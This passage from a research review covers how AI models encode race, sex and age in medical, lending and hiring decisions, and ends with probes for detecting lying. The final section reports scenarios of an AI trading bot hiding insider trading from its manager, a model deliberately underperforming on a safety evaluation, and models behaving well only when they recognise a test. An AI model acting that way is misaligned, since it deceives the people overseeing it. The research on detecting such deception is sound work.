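3. Within each combination, credit the concept with the largest weight first. Each later concept gets credit only for variation that the earlier ones haven't explained.
4. Add up each concept's credit as a share of the layer's total variation, and report the rest as unexplained.

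Suppose sex alone explains 30 per cent of the variation in a layer, income alone 12 per cent, and the two together 32 per cent. With a single combination led by sex, ICON would attribute 30 per cent to sex and 2 per cent to income, leaving 68 per cent unexplained. Separate probes for sex and income could make both look important.

In one test, Rane and colleagues pasted the outline of a microscope lens onto images of skin cancer and examined a network trained on images without this mark. ICON gave the mark less than 1 per cent of the total score for all concepts in the last two layers, however strongly the mark was correlated with melanoma in the test images. A linear probe's score for the mark rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent of the total.

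They then examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex and almost none of it to drinking. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. Training on fewer scans may explain some of the drop, but the result supports the view that the network had mostly been detecting sex.

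The way ICON divides credit avoids false alarms but may miss real problems. If a model used both race and overlapping signs of disease, ICON might attribute the whole overlap to disease. The method also assumes linear encoding and relies only on observing the model, so Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests. Their tests with real images used skin and brain scans, so it is unclear how well ICON would work on chest X-rays.

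### Removing demographics from chest X-ray models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed attributes from frozen activations and refitted a linear classifier for ten findings. Probes detected sex with an average AUROC of 0.942 and race with 0.83, but removing sex lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001 and removing race lowered it by 0.0015. Probes detected heart failure less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018. Removing age lowered it by 0.012. Because they refitted the classifier after each removal, a small drop shows that a classifier can perform nearly as well without the attribute, but the original classifier may still have used it.

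The classifier's AUROC differed by an average of 0.071 between the racial groups on which it did best and worst, and by 0.070 after race was removed. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap has other causes, but their method could hardly have changed the gap. It shifts every patient's representation in a racial group by the same amount, so a fixed linear classifier would still rank the patients within each group in the same order, and a group's AUROC could change only because the classifier was refitted.

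Shifting a whole group's scores can matter a great deal once a hospital applies a cut-off. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, measured errors at fixed cut-offs on CheXpert. They used LEACE to erase the linearly readable information about sex, race and age from frozen activations, then trained small neural networks to detect disease. Before erasure, the networks wrongly cleared ill patients under 40 more often than those in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one set of activations and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another, and lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02.

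The results for race were weaker. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points in one case, though the uncertainty range included no change, and only from 10.6 to 9.6 in the other. With the first set of activations, the networks wrongly cleared patients aged 80 and over slightly less often than the comparison group before erasure, and slightly more often afterwards. Because Askari and Golnari erased all three attributes together and repeated the experiment only three times, the improvement for younger patients can't be attributed to erasing age information alone.

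They also tested whether a model that encodes patients' demographics is more likely to reveal whose records it was trained on. An attacker trying to tell training records from others had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after it. Erasure therefore did not protect against this attack, although it was incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still read sex almost perfectly. Replacing the small neural network with a linear classifier reduced the attacker's AUROC to 0.694 without making diagnosis less accurate.

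### When would using age, sex or race be right?

A model's use of age isn't necessarily a flaw. An enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs are more common in older patients, and sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer. Yang and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model should rely on the attribute to the extent that the attribute causally affects the disease. They think race is more likely to have an indirect effect on the diseases they studied, for example through poverty. That connection varies between places and over time, so a model that learned it at one hospital may be wrong at another.

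A developer who wants to treat age groups fairly still has to choose which measure to equalise. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30 per cent risk, about 30 per cent have the disease. Yang and colleagues found that, when models predicted "no finding", those with more equal error rates across age groups tended to have less equal calibration (a correlation of −0.85). A doctor who acts on the stated risk would care about calibration, while a patient whose illness the model missed would care more about the error rate.

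Making a model's use of age and sex explicit would also have a practical benefit. A doctor who doesn't know that the model has already allowed for a patient's age may allow for it a second time. Hospitals normally have both age and sex on record and could enter them as separate inputs.

### The kidney equation

Medicine has had a similar argument about race in a much simpler model. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard equation from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, as *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* describes. It did so because Black participants in the original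 data had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

In the United States, patients start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If the hospital recorded a patient as Black, an estimate that would be 18 without the multiplier became 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and the patient had to get sicker before the waiting time began.

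According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020 that compared 26 approaches to estimating kidney function and heard testimony from patients and doctors. Accuracy was only one of its six criteria. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the others included the availability of the blood tests and the consequences for care. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation, refitted without race, and the US transplant network made race-neutral estimates mandatory in July 2022.

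The strongest argument for removal concerned transplants. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and found that the multiplier raised their estimates by 4.8 on average. Without it, they reached the transplant threshold of 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner. Critics also objected that hospitals didn't record race in a standard way and that there was no good way to apply the equation to people of mixed race.

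Defenders of the multiplier replied that it made the estimates more accurate. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* points out that under the 2009 equation, an estimate of 75 corresponded to nearly the same measured GFR in Black patients as in others, whereas under the 2021 equation the measured values differ considerably. This is expected, because a single equation fitted to both groups gives estimates that fall between the two. An estimate that is too low can also harm patients by leading to unnecessary diagnoses or withheld drugs. Deleting the multiplier from the old equation would have classed 981,038 more Black adults in the US as having chronic kidney disease, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. The task force chose a refitted equation instead, and a small study of diabetes drugs found that switching to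 it made little difference to dosing.

Both sides could cite evidence on accuracy. An earlier study had found that the multiplier improved accuracy over the whole range, but in the transplant study, estimates with the multiplier were too high near the transplant threshold of 20. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024), which pooled several studies, found that creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate GFR in Black patients, but the results varied widely. A variable that improves predictions on average can still be wrong to use for the transplant decision, because accuracy near the threshold matters more there than accuracy across all patients.

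A different blood test may reduce doctors' need to use race as a stand-in when they estimate kidney function. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), a study of adults in England, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. It found no evidence of such a difference for equations that included cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Developers of X-ray models can't yet replace race with a better measurement, because nobody knows which aspects of the image the networks use to recognise race.

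## When does race or gender inside a lending or hiring model become discrimination?

Although a hospital can sometimes justify letting a model use a patient's age or sex, a lender or employer can hardly ever justify basing a decision on race, and only rarely on sex. The argument in lending and hiring is therefore mostly about whether a model uses these traits and what counts as using them. A language model given a loan application can often infer the applicant's race from the name alone, and the bank has to find out whether that inference affects the decision.

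### A mortgage model that treats matched applicants alike

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the language model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model could only answer "approve" or "deny".

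The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. With this prompt, the race that a name suggests made no measurable difference to approval rates. A test of this size could easily miss a gap of half a percentage point, but a gap of more than one point is unlikely. Swapping the name is an intervention on the input instead of the activations, and it gives direct evidence about whether the model uses the race that a name suggests.

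Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the model's activations at the last token before the answer. At each layer, they subtracted the average for White names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it in the last layer.

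The difference began to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but it was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at both layers. Most of the growth therefore reflects larger activations overall. The fall in the last layer may also reflect a change in scale, since transformers rescale their activations just before the output. If the last layer had removed the racial difference, the activations for the two applications in a pair should have become more similar in direction there, but they became slightly less similar.

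To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. When they did this at the highest strength in layers 18 to 24, the model refused almost all of these applicants. Steering applicants with Black names towards the White average had much less effect, and steering in either direction rarely turned refusals into approvals.

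Like other steering experiments, this one shows that the model can use the difference, but not that it normally does. The vector is 1 per cent of the size of the activations, so steering with forty times the vector changes them by about 40 per cent, far more than changing the name does. The model also refuses nearly three-quarters of applications without steering, so a change that merely disrupted its calculations might turn approvals into refusals but seldom turn refusals into approvals.

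Tripathy and Buckmann used a placebo test to try to rule out such explanations. They made vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group, and these flipped far fewer decisions than the race vector did. But the placebo vectors were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number changed the model's activations less. A fairer placebo would have the same length as the race vector. The difference in length does support the more modest claim that the model represents something that separates names by race, not just differences between individual names.

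Another of their tests also compared vectors of different lengths. When they added the difference vector from layer 46 at layer 24, a multiplier of 10 was enough to flip every approval. They infer that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision. That may be true, but the vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so even a multiplier of 10 made a large change to the activations.

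Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated matched applicants alike, and the racial difference grew across their layers. In Qwen, however, steering mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black names. In Llama, steering did not reliably flip any decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the two permitted answers together received less than half the probability, which suggests that the steering had broken the model. These results make it hard to interpret the one-sided effect in Gemma as a general prejudice hidden by training.

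Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such vectors doesn't systematically change decisions. A model could fail that test even if it never treated two matched applicants differently. Still, a lender has some reason to care about the model's capacity to treat them differently, because a different prompt might lead it to do so.

### Realistic prompts bring out a gap in hiring

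Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that small additions to a prompt can create race and gender gaps in language models' interview decisions. They took real CVs from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With simple prompts, interview rates for matched candidates hardly differed. They then added details a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. These additions produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, and up to 15 for some combinations of model, context and wording.

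Gemma-3-12B, which had treated mortgage applicants alike, was one of the models that developed a gap. Every gap that appeared, in any model, favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In the mortgage experiment, pushing Gemma's activations towards the Black average had led to refusals. Hiring and lending are different tasks, but an auditor who used that result to predict Gemma's bias in hiring would have got the direction wrong.

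The gaps were also hard to predict from the prompt. When given a description of Meta, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps vanished when the models wrote out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10 per cent. Similar gaps remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the description's praise of diversity, which could otherwise have explained why the models favoured certain groups.

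A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any of the written justifications. Karvonen and Marks also examined the 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either. Nothing else in these CVs had changed, so the signal of race or gender must have affected the decisions, although names can also suggest social class.

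### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Instructions not to discriminate had failed, so Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They did this separately for race and gender, at every layer:

1. Run the model on a set of synthetic examples and average its activations for each of the two groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by how much that activation normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
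3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model processes an application, move its activations v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the White average lies at 6 along the race direction and the Black average at 2, so b = 4. For a candidate whose activations lie at 7, the formula subtracts 3u, which moves them to 4. It moves every other candidate to 4 as well, so later computations can't distinguish candidates along this direction. Ordinary erasure would set everyone to 0, which may be far from the model's normal values. In early trials, that simpler method left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

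The edit, known as affine concept editing, reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3-12B. In settings without a gap, it changed average acceptance rates by up to 1.8 points.

The gap existed before anyone edited the activations, so its shrinking is better evidence that the model uses the feature than the mortgage steering was. Acceptance rates also changed little, so the edit probably didn't close the gap just by making the model reject or accept everyone. Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Directions found from other examples reduced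 this gap too, which suggests that they capture something broader than names. However, a candidate's college indicates more than race, so the test can't establish exactly what the models responded to.

### When the edit does not carry over

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with smaller models. They asked Gemma 2B to accept or reject fictional applicants to universities and jobs. In the university test, it accepted 62 per cent of applicants with White names and 50 per cent of equally qualified applicants with Black names. Simply telling the model not to discriminate increased the bias, and some other instructions made it reject everyone.

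They then searched for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions in the model's activations. They chose the directions so that swapping this part of the activations between two applicants would affect the decision in the same way as swapping their names. At the best layer, the swap had this effect for up to 85 per cent of test pairs. To reduce bias, they replaced this part of each applicant's activations with its average across races.

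The bias score in the table measures how much decisions vary when the same applicant has an Asian, Black, Latino or White name. It ranges from 0 (no variation) to 50 (the most possible). The last three rows use the subspace found in the original university test.

| Test | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
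| Jobs | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Jobs, using the university subspace | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
| University, application as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 |
| University, race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 |

The race subspace found with university applications also worked on job applications, but not on a new layout. With the bulleted list, editing the subspace lowered the bias score by making the model reject almost everyone. When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging all the activations at that layer reduced the score about as much as averaging only the race subspace. In that test, the unedited model accepted 19 per cent of White applicants and 57 per cent of Black applicants, the reverse of its preference when it could infer race only from names. A lender that tests a model with names alone could therefore miss a bias that appears when a document states the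 applicant's race.

Karvonen and Marks's edit may have carried over better because their models were larger. It may also have done so because they edited every token at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed one token at one layer. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

Removing race may also be the wrong approach for some biases. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word about half the time. The base model did so 64.1 per cent of the time, and further training to make it safe and helpful raised this to 91.4 per cent. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether such associations were right, the same training reduced agreement from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent.

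Their explanation is that the further training taught the model to avoid racial bias when it detects that race is involved, but also made it more likely to treat "black" in these prompts as a colour. Replacing the activations for the two words with ones from a prompt about race lowered the share of biased answers from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent in a smaller Llama model. But if the model does treat "black" as a colour, some of its answers may not be about people, since many revolvers are black. The tests show that a model can represent race less and give more biased answers, but because they were word-matching tests, they don't show that a lender should make its model represent race more.

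### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a loan officer demands a larger deposit from Black applicants. Disparate impact means applying a rule that seems neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose high-school diploma requirement excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, though nobody had shown that a diploma mattered for the jobs.

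EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination is using an apparently neutral criterion that puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Other directives contain similar rules for sex discrimination.

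An accurate prediction doesn't excuse unequal treatment. A public utility in Los Angeles once made its female employees pay more into their pensions because women live longer than men on average. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful, because the law protects individuals and many women don't outlive the average man. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for insurance premiums in 2011. So showing that a race or sex feature improves a model's predictions doesn't establish that a lender may use it.

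A model doesn't discriminate in any of these ways just by encoding race. A loan officer who meets applicants in person usually knows their race, but breaks the law only by acting on it or by applying rules that disproportionately harm a racial group without justification.

Whether a model uses race or gender to reach its decisions matters most for disparate treatment and direct discrimination. EU law doesn't require an intention to discriminate, so a lender would struggle to defend a model that approved or refused the same application depending on the race suggested by the applicant's name. In the US, disparate treatment generally requires intent, and it is unclear how that applies to a model. A lender that keeps using a model it knows marks down Black applicants is in a weak position, but a lender that never checked could say it did not intend to discriminate, which gives lenders a reason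 not to check.

The same rules protect people in majority groups, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025, so a hiring model that favours Black and female candidates can also create liability.

Proxies for race or gender are harder to classify. Suppose a lending model doesn't use race itself but marks down graduates of Howard University, a historically Black university. If the lender chose that criterion to exclude Black applicants, this is disparate treatment. If the model learned it from past loans, the usual claim in the US would be disparate impact. EU law treats the use of some proxies as direct discrimination because they are inseparable from the protected attribute. For example, an employer that rejects a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex.

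A matched-pair test can't detect disparate impact or indirect discrimination, which start from the outcomes for each group. Suppose a model looks only at savings and approves 40 per cent of White applicants and 28 per cent of Black applicants, because the White applicants have more savings on average. Swapping the applicants' names would not change any decision, but the lender might still have to justify the rule. Tripathy and Buckmann gave both groups identical finances in their experiment, so the nearly equal approval rates they found don't measure disparate impact.

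An auditor usually doesn't need activations to check for discrimination. Changing the applicant's name is a more direct test of whether the model uses race than a probe is, and comparing approval rates measures outcomes. Activations become more useful when the auditor can't cleanly change race in the input, for instance because an applicant's letter hints at it through dozens of details.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

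The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. From 1977, the regulations under the Act also recognised disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for those regulations, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which states that the Act doesn't authorise disparate impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley.

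The CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of actions, and the agency finds no such language in the Act. Opponents replied that "on the basis of" can cover effects, and that a 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide for courts. They also argued that intent is hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. Supporters answered that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that intentionally uses a proxy. That answer does not cover a proxy that a model has learned without anyone's knowledge, which is the case that most worries critics of AI lending.

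The rule is part of a wider change. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Opponents are challenging the lending rule in court. The National Consumer Law Center's guide, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, describes a case in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed another on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

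Even if the rule survives, lenders can't ignore outcomes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and some states have similar laws. *Griggs* still applies to hiring, although applicants may have to sue without help from federal agencies. For a credit card company, however, federal liability now depends largely on whether it treats people differently because of a protected attribute. Evidence that a model causally uses race matters more under such a rule, because a gap in approval rates alone is no longer enough.

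### Is editing a race direction itself a use of race?

To edit a race direction, a developer has to label examples by race, and the edit is meant to change how race affects decisions. Someone could object that the edit is also a race-based decision. The CFPB raised a related concern when it argued that lenders worried about disparate-impact lawsuits might consider race when designing their policies.

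The closest well-known case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

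Moving every applicant's activations to the midpoint looks more like designing a fair test than throwing out its results. The developer makes the edit before anyone applies, uses the same formula for every applicant, and doesn't need to know an applicant's race. In these respects the edit resembles covering the names on CVs. The comparison would fail if the lender shifted only Black applicants' activations, which treats individuals differently by race, or kept adjusting the edit until approval rates matched, which aims at a racial result. Courts do not yet seem to have ruled on this distinction for edits to activations.

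Federal policy now also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that would otherwise struggle to get them. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary of the new rule, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies had withdrawn guidance encouraging these programmes. The new restrictions don't settle whether a midpoint edit is lawful, because they concern programmes that select borrowers by race or sex, and the edit doesn't select anyone.

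An edit can also overshoot and reverse the disparity. In Nguyen and Tan's university test, averaging the race subspace raised acceptance from 50 to 63 per cent for Black names and lowered it from 62 to 58 per cent for White names. A lender that deployed such a model would still be treating applicants unequally, so it would need to repeat the name swaps after the edit.

Finding the direction can also be difficult, because US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race outside mortgage lending. Some commenters on the CFPB's rule asked whether lenders could lawfully estimate race to check their own compliance. Karvonen and Marks avoided the problem by using synthetic examples, which contain no customer data.

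### The actual reasons for a refusal

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The official commentary on the regulation requires these reasons to be the factors the lender actually considered. If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The 2026 rule amended other parts of the regulation. US employers have no comparable general duty to explain why they rejected a candidate.

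The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar duty in 2025, in the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Karvonen and Marks's results show why a lender shouldn't rely on a refusal letter written by a language model, however convincing it is. The letter might correctly cite the applicant's low income even though the model would have approved the same application under another name.

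A lender can look for the actual reasons for a decision by changing one factor at a time and seeing whether the decision changes. This can miss reasons that overlap. If the applicant's income and debts would each lead to refusal on their own, improving only one won't change the decision, so the lender also has to test changing both together. A probe for low income can't replace these tests, but features could help with long documents, where the lender may not know which factors to try. For instance, if a feature for gaps in employment is active, the lender can remove the gap from the application and run the model again.

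A lender could also keep the language model out of the final decision. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk from tabular data less well than established methods, but are good at extracting information from text. The language model could extract facts such as income and length of employment from the documents, and a simple formula could use them to make the decision. The lender could then list the exact factors behind each decision, but would still have to check that the language model extracts the same facts whatever the applicant's name.

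## Can a probe show that a model is lying or knows it is being tested?

Lying is harder to detect from a model's outputs than discrimination, which a lender can check for by changing the applicant's name and comparing the decisions. A good lie looks like an honest answer, and safety tests may not help, since a model that recognises a test might behave well only while it lasts. Researchers have therefore tried to detect both lying and awareness of a test from activations.

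### What the label "lie" can mean

The first of these probes were built to detect truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell collected about 6,000 statements on subjects such as cities, animals and inventions, half of them altered to make them false, and trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. If such a probe classifies a model's own answer as false, the model may be lying. Levinstein and Herrmann soon cast doubt on this inference with tests on negated sentences, which suggested that the probes had detected something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

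Later researchers labeled examples by the instruction behind a statement instead of by the statement itself. They give a model the same sentence twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive, and fit a probe to tell the two apart. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the" but not whether "largest" or "smallest" follows. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, argue that this forces the probe to learn intent instead of content, but the label records only which instruction the model received. They also describe a 2024 test by Levy, in which classifiers of this kind mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

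Safety researchers most want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. False statements, instructed lies and attempts to mislead often occur together, but not always. A model that repeats a popular myth makes a false statement without lying. A model that plays a liar in a story follows its instructions without trying to fool the user, and a model can mislead someone using only true statements.

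### A strong result and a correction

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instruction pairs and simple role-play, then tested them on more realistic scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B. In one scenario, the model acts as a trading bot, trades on an inside tip against company policy, then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

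The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged that this was not good enough for a robust defence. The 1 per cent rate was also set on chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest trading bot.

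Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the detection rates and found a discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the chat responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off from the averages instead, the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a cut-off.

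### Lies that score lower than honest answers

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a broader test, with 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all generated by four open models. Probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than chance on most of the datasets at the 1 per cent cut-off.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied the hardest dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it does know. The benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama's answers, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the probe would give 0.88 here but make it fail on datasets where it now works, and a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of lie wouldn't know whether to reverse it. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer usually ranked these lies above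 honest answers, but none of the lies reached the cut-off.

Part of the difficulty comes from the wording of the answers. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, so a rule that only checks whether the answer denies knowledge achieves an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." They tested directions computed as the difference between the model's mean activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. On these identical sentences, their main directions did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen, although one did better on Mistral.

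They then built a "knowledge direction", meant to track whether the model knows an answer rather than whether it is lying. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they put the same denial of knowing the answer as the model's reply, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. If the direction shows that the model knows the answer, the denial is a lie. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This approach seems more promising than looking for a general signature of lying, but it only works for lies about what the model knows. Even with such improvements, no detector in their comparison caught half of the lies on any model when the cut-off flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers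 in each dataset.

### How does anyone know that the model lied?

Poor scores on a benchmark may also reflect bad labels. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusals to check a related Liars' Bench dataset, in which Llama gives wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. That model's answer differed from the supposedly correct one for 34 per cent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled as honest. Some of the answers labelled as lies may therefore have been correct.

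Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that strategic deception is even harder to label, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and aims. They give the example of a stick insect, which deceives predators by its shape. They compare it with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play, which may have learned that whining gets it outside, and a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. To tell the dog from the poker player, an observer has to see how the behaviour changes with the audience's beliefs, for instance whether the dog stops whining once its owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

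Role-play causes a second problem. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a guard who has to tell the President whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

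Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They didn't see the same effect when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. If someone labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere, they might be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

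Researchers can reduce these doubts by labelling only cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But a detector that does well on these cases may have learned to recognise only deception that the model puts into words, much of which a developer could catch by reading the reasoning. Smith and colleagues argue that a high score on today's examples can't show that a detector would catch a capable model deceiving strategically, though they don't claim that detection is impossible.

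### Misleading someone with the truth

In an American perjury case, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true but misleading, because he had also had a personal account. Such an answer contains no false statement for a truth probe to detect.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested whether models can mislead without lying. It used 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading but true answer. The misleading answer to what a hippopotamus eats, for example, was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When Berger asked for a misleading but true answer and gave two examples, Gemma-2-9B picked the misleading answer for 74 of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67. Mistral-7B picked it for 22, fewer than random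 choice would produce.

Berger then ran all three kinds of answer through each model and applied truth probes. Some were trained on isolated statements, and others on the same statements placed in a short dialogue as answers to questions. The table shows the percentage of answers each probe flagged.

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Statements | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
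| Llama | Dialogues | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemma | Statements | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral | Statements | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |

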